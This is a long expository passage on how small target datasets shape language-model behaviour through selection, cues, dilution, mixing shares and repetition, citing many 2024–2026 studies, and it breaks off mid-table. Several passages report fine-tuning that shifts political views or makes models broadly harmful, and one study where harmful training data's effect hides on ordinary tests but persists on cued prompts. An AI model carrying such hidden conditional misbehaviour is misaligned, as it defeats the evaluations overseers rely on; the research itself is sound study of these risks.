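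An even smaller sample had wider effects in a study of political views. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and gave them right-leaning answers in one dataset and left-leaning answers in another. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they passed content moderation. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each dataset separately, then questioned the resulting models on ten other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

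Each dataset moved the average score by about 0.2 in its own direction. Scores on questions about neutral subjects, such as jigsaw puzzles, barely changed. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model left by 0.15.

Other measurements give smaller effects. On 1,506 questions from US opinion polls, which can be scored without a judge, GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047. This gap fell to 0.008 after the right-leaning training and rose to 0.072 after the left-leaning training. The same datasets moved Google's Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on the judge's scale. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) also found that political shifts weaken as questions get further from the training topic. But the spread also occurs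 with other data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues found that a small number of openly ideological examples affected unrelated topics.

This reach has both benefits and risks for a developer, because a sample large enough to change a model can also change it in ways the developer did not want. When Graham and colleagues asked the right-leaning model open questions, such as what it thought about immigrants, a judge classed 28% of its answers as extreme, compared with none from the original GPT-4.1, although nothing in the economics data required such answers.

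### The selection explanation

Fine-tuning on 200 answers about economics can change the views a model expresses on criminal justice. The usual explanation is that the model already has the behaviour and the sample selects it. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, including free-market economists and activists, and a model that predicts this text well must be able to imitate them all. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to imitate one kind of writer, including that writer's other habits and opinions.

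A simple calculation shows why this could take so few examples. Suppose one in a thousand of the writers a model can imitate behaves as the target users want, and each target example is k times as likely to come from such a writer as from any other. If training worked like ideal statistical inference, n examples would change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × k^n.

With k = 2, ten examples raise the odds from 1 to 999 to roughly even, and twenty raise them to about a thousand to one. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula exactly, and its examples aren't independent evidence. But the formula captures the main idea that choosing among known behaviours takes much less data than learning a new one. If the old odds are zero, no number of examples can select the behaviour.

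In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison speculated that GPT-3 was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired behaviour, and that its training data was broad enough to support nearly any position. Kew and colleagues connect their results to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models gain their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them which format to use.

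If the explanation is right and the model already has the behaviour, a few examples in the prompt should bring it out without any training. Graham and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with five economics answers at a time. The left-leaning answers moved the model's views on the ten other subjects by about 0.15 on average, roughly three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning. The right-leaning answers moved them by only about 0.01, although fine-tuning on the full set moved them by 0.2. The left-leaning result fits selection well, but the right-leaning one shows that training can do something five examples in a prompt can't, perhaps because it overcomes tendencies left by earlier safety training.

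Evidence also comes from models' internal activity. Soligo (2025) compared models that had become generally harmful after fine-tuning on one of three narrow subjects: insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports. In each case, training had shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction (similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical). Removing the direction found in one model made the others behave well again. Training on three unrelated datasets is unlikely to have created the same new feature from nothing each time, so it probably strengthened one that the models already had.

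The explanation also accounts for the larger effects in larger models, which have presumably learned to imitate more kinds of writers in more detail. But the largest original model in the GPT-3 experiment was also the most toxic, so it had the most room to improve.

### What happens when the sample has competition

The selection formula also predicts the effect of generic data, which makes the view easier to test. If generic examples favour the opposite behaviour as strongly as target examples favour the desired one, each generic example cancels one target example, and a model that had to settle on a single kind of writer would follow the larger source. The formula makes 80 target texts look powerful on their own, but it also predicts that 800 generic texts of this kind would outweigh them. Generic examples that either kind of writer would be equally likely to produce would change nothing.

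Most of the experiments above don't test whose behaviour a model follows when scarce target data is mixed with abundant generic data. The last stage of training for GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 used only the target sample, and training on it last may have an effect of its own. The multilingual studies mixed their sources, but the sources differed only in language.

Graham and colleagues ran the most direct test, though only at one ratio. They repeated the economics training with 200 generic examples added to each set of 200. These covered programming, productivity and practical advice, with no obvious political content, and the model saw each economics answer as many times as before. The leftward shift fell by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, and the rightward shift almost disappeared, falling to 0.02. Both shifts should hardly have changed if small samples worked regardless of the data mixed with them.

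Assuming that the generic examples alone would have left GPT-4.1's politics unchanged, the degree of tracking was about 0.5 for the left-leaning data and 0.1 for the right-leaning data. Target and generic data each made up half of the mix, so the left-leaning sample had about as much influence as its share would suggest, and the right-leaning sample had much less. These figures are for subjects outside economics, where the prompts didn't resemble the target data. The model may have kept more of the trained lean on economics.

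The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, and that dilution weakens a sample more when it opposes the model's existing tendency. This fits the selection explanation if the generic examples weren't neutral. A helpful answer about spreadsheets contains no politics, but it is typical of the ordinary assistant, whose opinions lean left, so it is evidence for that character and against the free-market economist. The study also found that the political shift on other topics weakened when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a standard chatbot tone while keeping their content, which supports the same explanation. The academic tone had apparently helped mark the answers as the work of a different kind of writer.

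Dilution doesn't always work so well. According to Soligo, mixing bad medical advice with good advice on many other subjects failed to keep the resulting misbehaviour confined to medicine. So a small sample can sometimes still influence a model's wider behaviour despite being mixed with examples of good behaviour, and nobody has a rule that predicts when this will happen.

A small sample may also be too little when the model knows little about what it is meant to learn. A pretrained model can already reply in Swedish or use formal address, but it may barely represent the values of a community that has written little online. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that their method might struggle with under-represented cultures for this reason. Kew and colleagues saw the equivalent problem with languages. Llama 2 had encountered hardly any Greek, Hindi or Icelandic in pretraining. Multilingual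 fine-tuning taught it to answer in those languages, but its replies were mostly nonsense, even though they looked convincing at first. A similar failure with values would be harder to notice, because a fluent answer can give a stereotype of a culture instead of its actual views.

Supporters of small samples can reasonably answer the point about competition by noting that the 80 texts did compete with a larger source. GPT-3 had already trained on millions of times as much text, including plenty that contradicted the chosen values, yet the 80 texts had the stronger influence on most of the test topics. A developer who controls the training order can get the same advantage by training on the target data last, and doesn't need to mix it with conflicting generic data. On this account, the number of examples needed depends much more on how clearly they identify the behaviour than on the size of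 the generic corpus.

Defenders of this view can also partly answer the objection about unfamiliar values. Models now learn from more text than they did in 2021, so a small sample can select from more behaviours. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version improved substantially on the smaller one even in its weakest languages, though its replies in them were still poor. This answer works best for populations already well represented in pretraining data, which are usually not the ones for whom a developer has only a small sample.

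## The view that the model keeps both behaviours and the prompt decides

A model can learn behaviours from both sources and follow the one that fits the prompt, replying formally to some prompts and chattily to others. If so, the proportions of the training data matter most for prompts that don't indicate which source they came from.

### What a perfect fit would do

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are target data. Half of the target prompts mention a permit, but only one in a thousand generic prompts does. The training data contains 500 target prompts about permits and 99 generic ones, so about 83% of the replies to permit prompts are in the target style. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would answer permit prompts in the target style at the same rate. For a prompt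 that makes up the same fraction of both sources, the rate would be 1%, the target data's share of the training data.

In general, if s is that share,

odds that a prompt came from the target data = s / (1 − s) × P(prompt | target) / P(prompt | generic).

On this view, the odds that the model follows the target population's behaviour are the product of two factors. The first is the ratio of target to generic data in the mix, and the second is how many times more typical the prompt is of the target data than of the generic data. If target data makes up 1% of the mix and the prompt is 500 times more typical of it, the odds are 1/99 × 500, or about 5 to 1. This is the same rule as the selection formula for small samples, except that the evidence comes from the prompt instead of training examples.

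*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If a model fits its training text exactly, it predicts by averaging over the hidden sources the text might have come from, weighting each one by its probability given the prompt.

With two sources, the weight on the target data is also the degree of tracking, just as the target data's share was for the reward model that averaged two groups' verdicts. Here, though, it changes with the prompt:

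| Target data's share | Neutral prompt | 10 times more typical of target data | 100 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The view that the model follows the larger source is therefore correct for neutral prompts, but it can be badly wrong for others. Several weak features can have the same effect as one decisive feature, because the likelihood ratios of independent features multiply. Nine independent features that are each twice as common in target prompts as in generic ones shift the odds towards the target population by a factor of 2^9 = 512.

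A language model writes one token at a time, and the start of its reply becomes part of the text it is continuing. A formal opening is strong evidence that the text comes from the target source. If target data makes up 1% of the mix, an ideal model would therefore give a fully formal reply to a neutral prompt 1% of the time, rather than make every reply slightly formal. If the software always picks the most likely continuation instead of sampling, the formal replies will probably disappear.

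Small networks can come close to this ideal. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mixtures of simple tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own proportions of different balls, and the network predicted each draw from the previous ones. With few urns, the networks behaved as if they worked out which urn the draws came from. With many urns, they ignored the individual urns and relied on how often each type of ball had come up so far. With an intermediate number, they first relied on these counts and learned to recognise the urns later in training.

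A formula that blended these two strategies, with only three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. In a version with linear regression problems, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that a network switches from the simpler strategy to the more complex one once the reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity. A developer with two sources has few "urns", which should help. But a target source that supplies 1% of the examples contributes little to the loss, so by the same reasoning a model might learn to recognise it late or not at all.

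### Bird names and a 19th-century persona

The formula assumes that the model has already learned which features distinguish the sources. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that it may need generic data to learn them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on requests to name a bird. In the target data, every request began with the user name Michael, and the answer was one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Arctic Yager". The generic data contained the same kinds of request from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use.

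The researchers then asked ten questions unrelated to birds, such as questions about immigration or the number of US states. A language model judged whether each answer sounded like a person from the 19th century. After training on 600 target examples alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael sounded that way. With 20,000 generic examples added, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it. The average for James and Alice never rose above 6.1%.

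This result fits poorly with both of the other views. The 600 target examples made up less than 3% of the largest mix, yet they determined most answers to Michael, and they had very little effect when used alone. The degree of tracking does not work as a scale here, because the mixed Qwen3-8B model showed the behaviour almost nine times as often as the target-only model.

Longer training doesn't explain the increase. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it for the same number of steps on 100 target and 20,500 generic examples, only 7.7% of its answers to Michael showed the persona, so the number of target examples still mattered. In a separate series with the total fixed at 5,000 examples, the persona was most common when target data made up somewhere between 2% and 15% of the mix, and it almost disappeared at 60%.

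The type of generic data mattered even more. The table gives the percentage of answers to Michael that showed the persona. In the first three rows, the mix contained 200 target and 4,800 generic examples. The last row comes from separate runs with various amounts of data.

| Generic data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Audubon's names that are still in use | 39.8 | 32.0 |
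| Other modern bird names | 41.0 | 45.7 |
| General instructions and answers | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |

The list used for the first row gave the wrong species for five birds, and correcting it raised Qwen3-8B's figure to 77.5%. The generic data apparently helped most when it differed from the target data in little except the user name and the age of the bird names. General instructions didn't provide that contrast, which may be why unrelated examples also weakened the political effect of the economics answers in the study by Graham and colleagues.

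The percentages are probably too high, because the judge was lenient. One of the researchers reread 220 Gemma-3-4b-it answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained just a few archaic or historical fragments. A stricter reader accepted 27.5% of a subset of 40 answers. But even the fragments appeared only in answers to Michael, so the effect of the name doesn't depend on how strict the judge was.

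It is also unclear how far the result extends. Both models are small, and the researchers trained only adapters (small sets of added weights) rather than the whole network. In the fixed-total series, they excluded four Qwen3-8B runs in which the persona had spread to at least 10% of answers to prompts without a name. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, also had a large effect. With plain gradient descent, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to the other prompts, so the name did not make the persona more likely.

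### How contrasting data makes a cue work

Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a simple regression model. Every target example contains both a task (naming a bird) and a cue (the name Michael), so the target data can't show which of them goes with the archaic style. The test questions contain the cue without the task, so they measure only the part of the behaviour that the model has linked to the cue.

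Let x be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and y the part it attributes to the cue, with the full behaviour equal to 1. Training then amounts to minimising

n_p(1 − x − y)² + q n_c x² + a x² + c y².

The first term is the error on the n_p target examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The second term is the error on the n_c generic examples, which involve the task but not the behaviour. The number q measures how closely the generic task resembles the target task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the cue.

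The last two terms are a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured in examples. Attributing the behaviour to the task adds the same penalty as *a* examples of the task without the behaviour, and attributing it to the cue adds the same penalty as *c* examples of the cue without the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because a whole type of request is a far stronger signal inside the network than one name.

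At the minimum, c × y = (a + q n_c) × x = n_p(1 − x − y). Solving for y, which the paper calls L, gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

The term c/n_p shrinks as the developer adds target examples, and c/(a + q n_c) shrinks with more matching generic examples. Both have to be small for the cue to work. The paper illustrates this with a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000. Without generic data, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03, so the model attributes nearly everything to the task. Adding 100,000 matching examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76.

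| Generic examples added | L if q = 1 | L if q = 0.1 | L if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Contrast with generic examples can't replace target data. However many generic examples the developer adds, L stays below 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 target examples and 0.06 for 100. This fits the weak result of the run with 100 target examples. However, the constants are illustrative rather than estimated, and L isn't the percentage of answers that show the behaviour.

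The equation matches the general shape of the results but not all the details. For a fixed total, it predicts a best target share of about √q / (1 + √q), which is one half when the generic data matches perfectly. In the bird-name experiment the best shares were far lower, although both sources used the same requests. The equation also implies that target data alone can never have much effect, but Clarke and colleagues report that large enough amounts sometimes do. It also leaves out the optimiser, although the effect of the name depended on it.

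If the explanation is broadly right, the developer with 5,000 formal conversations should mark them with a consistent cue, such as a line naming the public service, and include generic answers to similar questions without that line. Half a million conversations about cooking and programming would do much less to teach the model what the line means.

### Cues that nobody chose

Developers rarely plan their cues. They assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each with its own typical wording and layout, and a model can learn to treat those features as cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours of the Tulu 3 models to their published training data. For each unwanted reply, their tool found training replies with similar features and checked which features the corresponding prompts had in common.

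Tulu 3 sometimes answers with code when a request merely uses elaborate, formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. If a developer's target users write formally, their style could unexpectedly trigger behaviour the model learned from other people's data.

Mathematical notation had a similar effect. In one mathematics dataset, which made up 6.8% of the mix, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of that dataset's answers used a Python algebra package, which Tulu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it often invented the package's output.

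The researchers also tested whether the mix of training examples sets the strength of such a link. In more than 100,000 training examples, the answer to a mathematics question in two numbered parts ended with the hope that it was correct. The researchers retrained the model with varying numbers of these examples, some with the closing phrase and some without. How often the new models used the phrase depended on the mix, and they never used it if the training data didn't contain it. This roughly matches the ideal formula, in which the reply to a prompt with the cue is determined by the frequencies among training examples with that cue.

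A small source can also determine how the model responds to prompts that belong to no source. About 250 training examples contain a question about when somebody invented something they didn't invent, and a reply that corrects the mistake. Tulu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding examples in which the reply accepted true claims reduced the error, and the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. As with the bird names, contrasting examples taught the model what its reply should depend on.

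Tulu 3's answers likewise name its own developer as the maker of other companies' models, although only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts concern its identity. These prompts are probably the heavily repeated hand-written examples, so repetition may have contributed to these false answers.

Neither scale nor later training reliably removes these links. Murray and colleagues found them in versions of Tulu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and later preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved just as strangely. It answered "no" all 20 times it was asked "Does 2+5=7?" and none of the 20 times it was asked "Can 2+5=7?". Its training data isn't public, and the cause is unknown.

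But the links between prompts and behaviours are easy to disturb. Placing any text before the invention questions made Tulu 3 deny fewer true claims, even when that text was examples of denial. The researchers suspect that the model learned the format only for short, isolated questions. Long system prompts also reduced but did not eliminate unwanted behaviours in Claude models. A developer who tests a cue in single questions may therefore overestimate how well it works in a long conversation.

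Dilution can also hide a source's influence from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful training data with harmless data. The harmful data's effect vanished or nearly vanished on ordinary questions, but remained on prompts resembling that data's source.

### Explicit labels

Even a deliberate label, which should be the strongest cue, can fail to separate two behaviours fully. Developers train some models both to reason at length and to answer directly, and the user selects a mode with a tag. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models given the direct-answer tag still drifted into reasoning, using words such as "wait" as they reconsidered. An improved training recipe cut the number of these words on a set of mathematics problems from 5,917 to 522, and the average length of direct answers from 1,085 to 585. *Path-Lock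 Expert* (2026) still found reasoning leaking into the direct mode of released models, which it describes as "a softened form of thinking".

The improved recipe used more data overall, moderately more direct answers, and a first phase that taught only reasoning. It also drew the examples for the two modes from different questions, which worked better than answering the same question both ways. This seems to conflict with the bird-name results, where close matches gave the best contrast. Nobody has yet established when a developer should match the two sources or keep them separate.

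Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising sources when the labels are missing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial text from 32 possible sets of grammar rules. Some models were trained without labels, and others were trained with half of the texts carrying full labels that identified the rules in use. They then gave each model the unlabelled start of a text and measured how often it completed the text grammatically.

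| Length of the prompt, in tokens | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The labelled models apparently learned to rely on the label and became poor at inferring the rules from a few tokens, though with longer prompts they did as well as the unlabelled models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) partly guards against this reliance on labels by putting web addresses in front of documents for most of pretraining and leaving them out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without them. Higuchi and colleagues' models had seen half of their texts without labels and still did poorly on short prompts, so some unlabelled training isn't always enough.

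### Intended users who give no cue

Many of the people a model is meant to serve write prompts that give little evidence of which population the writer belongs to. For example, someone in the target country might ask in standard English how to renew a passport, without naming the country. In the ideal case, the model shows that person the target behaviour only as often as it occurs in the data, which is 0.5% of the time for the developer with 5,000 conversations.

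An average across users can hide how much the model's behaviour depends on the prompt. Suppose target data makes up 1% of the mix, and 60% of the intended users write prompts that are 500 times more typical of the target data than of the generic data, while the other 40% write neutral ones. The average degree of tracking is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.5. A reader could take this to mean that the model follows the target data halfway for everyone, but it serves most of these users well and the rest hardly at all. Test prompts written by the volunteers who supplied the target data would raise the average further, because those prompts are the most likely to contain cues that point to that data.

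People may also give hints that the model doesn't use. In one test from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 usually used the word "some" to describe the quantity of eggs in a picture of a basket. It switched to "half" for a user who wrote "I am from China", but not for one who gave only indirect hints of being Chinese. For Brazil, indirect hints such as the name Lucas changed the answer to "half", and an explicit statement changed it back to "some". This is a single picture, but it shows that a clearer cue doesn't always have a larger effect. By contrast, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one culturally specific word at the start of a prompt could be enough to shift a model towards that culture.

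The language of the question can also serve as a cue, but it doesn't help people who write in the language of the generic data. A developer whose assistant serves only the target users can put the same cue in the system prompt during training and in every real conversation. If the assistant also serves other people, the developer first has to find out who is asking, and telling a model the user's group doesn't guarantee that it will answer as that group would want.

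## Whether the share or the number of target examples matters

A developer who can't collect more target data still has to choose how much generic data to mix with it. Suppose the developer mixes the 5,000 formal conversations with ten million generic ones instead of one million. Their share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, but their number stays the same. If influence depends on share, the formal conversations lose about nine-tenths of their influence, and enough generic data will make the influence of any fixed sample negligible. The extra generic data needn't weaken the sample's influence if that influence depends on number instead.

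Researchers have mostly studied this question in pretraining, where they can vary the share, number and repetition of target examples separately. They usually measure how well a model recalls or predicts target text, which is easier to score than behaviour.

### When a fifth of the data teaches nothing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up a fifth of its training data. They mixed web pages with generated biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They then gave the trained models sentences that named a person and stopped just before one of these facts, and counted how often the models completed the fact exactly.

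Models with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix containing 320,000 biographies, scored close to zero when biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less. Accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on a mix containing 1.28 million biographies, scored almost zero at a 30% share and 80% at a 40% share. Accuracy changed just as abruptly with model size when the share was fixed.

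Longer training didn't make up for the low share. Gu and colleagues extended one 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero.

Their explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount of information, and training favours whatever reduces the loss most. The first bits spent on web text are very valuable, because they capture common words and grammar, but each further bit is worth less. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A / M^α, where C, A and α are constants, the next bit spent on web text reduces the total loss by

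(1 − s) × αA / M^(α+1),

where s is the target data's share. The biographies don't have diminishing returns, because every fact is equally common. A bit spent on them is always worth s × p, where p is how often any one fact comes up within the target data.

An ideal model therefore spends its capacity on web text until the next bit there is worth less than a bit of biography. It then spends all further capacity on biographies until it has learned them all. A slightly smaller model, or a slightly lower share, leaves the biographies just below the point at which they become worth learning. Setting the two values equal gives the critical share:

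s / (1 − s) = αA / (p × M^(α+1)).

For small shares, the critical share is therefore proportional to 1 / M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they trained models on data in which 10,000 biographies made up 1% of the total, showing some biographies much more often than others, and found the lowest frequency at which each model learned them. The measured exponent was 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

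In the formula, the frequency of each fact in the whole training stream, s × p, must exceed the threshold, so share alone does not determine whether a model learns the fact. If a developer doubles the number of equally common facts without raising their total share, each fact becomes half as frequent and the critical share doubles. In that case, collecting more target data can reduce what a small model learns from it.

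Discarding some of the target data can increase the total amount a model learns from it. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies at shares of up to 30%. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random quarter of them, accuracy over all the original people rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned most of the biographies it still saw. Accuracy rose to 39.8% when they kept 56.25%, but fell back to nearly zero when they kept 62.5%.

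Stating the facts more briefly is less wasteful. With real Wikipedia biographies at a fixed 10% share, the researchers added short records containing only a name, birth date and occupation. The model learned four times as many facts when these records amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, and twenty times as many at 30%.

Facts about invented people are a hard test, because nothing in the web text helps a model guess them. Each biography is also one of hundreds of thousands, while a habit such as formal address appears in almost every target reply, so by the same formula the habit's critical share should be far lower. Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to expect a small model to miss facts about a community, but a weaker reason to expect it to miss the community's habits. Skills can still have a threshold. Gu and colleagues saw the same abrupt start when models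 learned to calculate the slope of a line from examples mixed into mathematical web pages. They expect the threshold to be less visible in real datasets, which mix easy and difficult material.

### Twenty passes over the same German text

Sedova and colleagues, mostly at Apple, studied how the number of target examples and their repetition affect results, using more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the target data was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German web text, and the generic data was English web text that never ran out. The patterns were similar for French, Swahili, mathematics and other specialised text.

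The number of passes over the target data is again r = h × D_total / D_target, where h is the target share, D_total is the number of tokens in the run, and D_target is the number of distinct target tokens. In a run of 14.3 billion tokens with 50 million distinct German tokens, a 5% German share means about 14 passes over the German data, and a 20% share means about 57.

Loss on unseen German text fell with repetition, then rose as the model started to memorise. Sedova and colleagues report that, for a given model, the number of passes through the German data determined when the rise began, whatever combination of share and sample size produced that number. The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Earlier advice, based on training with a single repeated source, was to stop at about four. In a mixture, only the target data repeats, and the researchers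 say the steady supply of fresh English text holds back memorisation.

With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model but only 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger model's run was more than five times as long. Those shares therefore amount to about 19 passes over the German data for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. The best share fell fivefold while the best number of passes hardly changed, which is hard to explain if the share is what matters.

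To predict the loss, Sedova and colleagues first estimate how much the repeated German text is worth. They convert it into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D_T = D_target × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))].

The first pass counts in full and later passes count for less. The constant r₁ sets how quickly the value fades, and D_T can never exceed (1 + r₁) × D_target. The total effective data is then

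D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T,

where τ is the value of a target token relative to a generic one. The table applies the first formula to the run of 14.3 billion tokens, with r₁ set to 10 for illustration.

| German share | Passes over the German text | German text, as equivalent fresh tokens | English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 135 million | 14.2 billion |
| 5% | 14 | 418 million | 13.6 billion |
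| 10% | 29 | 518 million | 12.9 billion |
| 20% | 57 | 548 million | 11.4 billion |

Doubling the share from 10% to 20% adds the equivalent of only 30 million fresh German tokens and costs 1.4 billion English ones. For a model of fixed size, the predicted loss on German text is

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γh.

Here E is the loss that no amount of data would remove, A and α describe how fast loss falls as data is added, and γh is an added loss that rises with the target share. The constants A and α are fitted separately from those in the capacity formula.

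This law contradicts the claim that generic data always overwhelms the target data. If a developer keeps the same German text and the same number of passes over it but adds English text, the German share falls. But the effective data grows and the term γh shrinks, so the predicted loss on German falls. The law contains no critical share, so it can't describe the sudden start of learning that Gu and colleagues saw. It also can't reproduce the rise in loss within a single overfitting run, because at a fixed share D_eff only grows as training continues.

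The law is still useful for choosing a mixture. Typically, a run with the best share could have matched the loss of a run with the law's recommended share while using 26% fewer tokens. For a rival formula that treated repeated tokens as new, the figure was 88%. The number of passes over the scarce data needn't be exact either. In tests with Wikipedia and scientific papers as two scarce sources, a wide range of numbers of passes did at least as well as the best number would have with 10% less training.

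Repeating target text only partly makes up for having too little of it. When Sedova and colleagues supplied about 60 billion distinct German tokens, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss, and mixing in English no longer helped. When target data was scarce, training on less closely matched text could also work better than repeating the closest matches more often. In one experiment with high-quality English text as the target, training on the top 1% of documents (26 million tokens) gave a loss of 2.80, while training on a larger set from the 90th to 99th percentiles gave 2.33. The top 1% did better only when the two sets were the same size.

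### Why short trials recommend the wrong share

Developers often choose a share by testing several mixes in short runs and using the best one in the full run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, showed that this method can fail badly when the target data is scarce. They mixed 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles with web text and measured loss on unseen articles. In a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, their 1.17-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss with 15% Wikipedia text, which meant about five passes over the Wikipedia data.

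In a trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run, using Wikipedia alone worked best, which overestimated the best share for the full run by 85 percentage points. Such a short run repeats the articles only twice even when it uses nothing else, so the trial can't be used to measure the harm from repeating them more often. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the Wikipedia sample to one-sixteenth, each share gave the same number of passes through the articles in the trial as in the full run, and the error fell to 10 points. With biomedical abstracts as the target data, the same correction reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

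The correction failed for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, raising the error with Wikipedia text from 25 points to 55. This model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and Zhou and colleagues think that a sixteenth of the sample left it with too little distinct text. The trial matched the full run in both share and repetition, so the best mixture depends on the number of distinct examples as well.

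### Larger models and the best number of passes

Over the same 3.74-billion-token run, the best number of passes fell from about 24 for the 30-million-parameter model to about five for the two largest. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar fall using 100 million target tokens at a fixed share of 80%. With text derived from Wikipedia, the best count they tested was 48 passes for a model with 35 million parameters, 32 for one with 50 million and 24 for one with 80 million.

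They checked the effect on a 520-million-parameter model with a corpus of formal mathematics and code. Eight passes over the corpus gave a lower loss than sixteen in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), and used half as many training tokens. Four passes did worse than eight. The share was 80% throughout, so it can't explain these differences. But each extra pass also made the run longer and added more generic text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

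Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to shortlist the number of passes. At several small model sizes, a developer measures how much each count's loss exceeds the lowest loss, extrapolates that gap to the intended size and keeps the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. At both 200 million and 520 million parameters, the shortlists for medical and legal text included the best of the seven counts originally tested. Reusing the 80-million-parameter model's best count at 520 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats for medical text and 2.49 for legal text compared with the best shortlisted count.

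Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, seem to report the opposite, that larger models benefit from slightly more repetition. The results differ because they kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant, so a model twice as large trained on twice as many tokens. When they instead kept the total number of training tokens constant, the best number of passes fell with model size, as in the other work.

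| Target data | What stayed fixed as models grew | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
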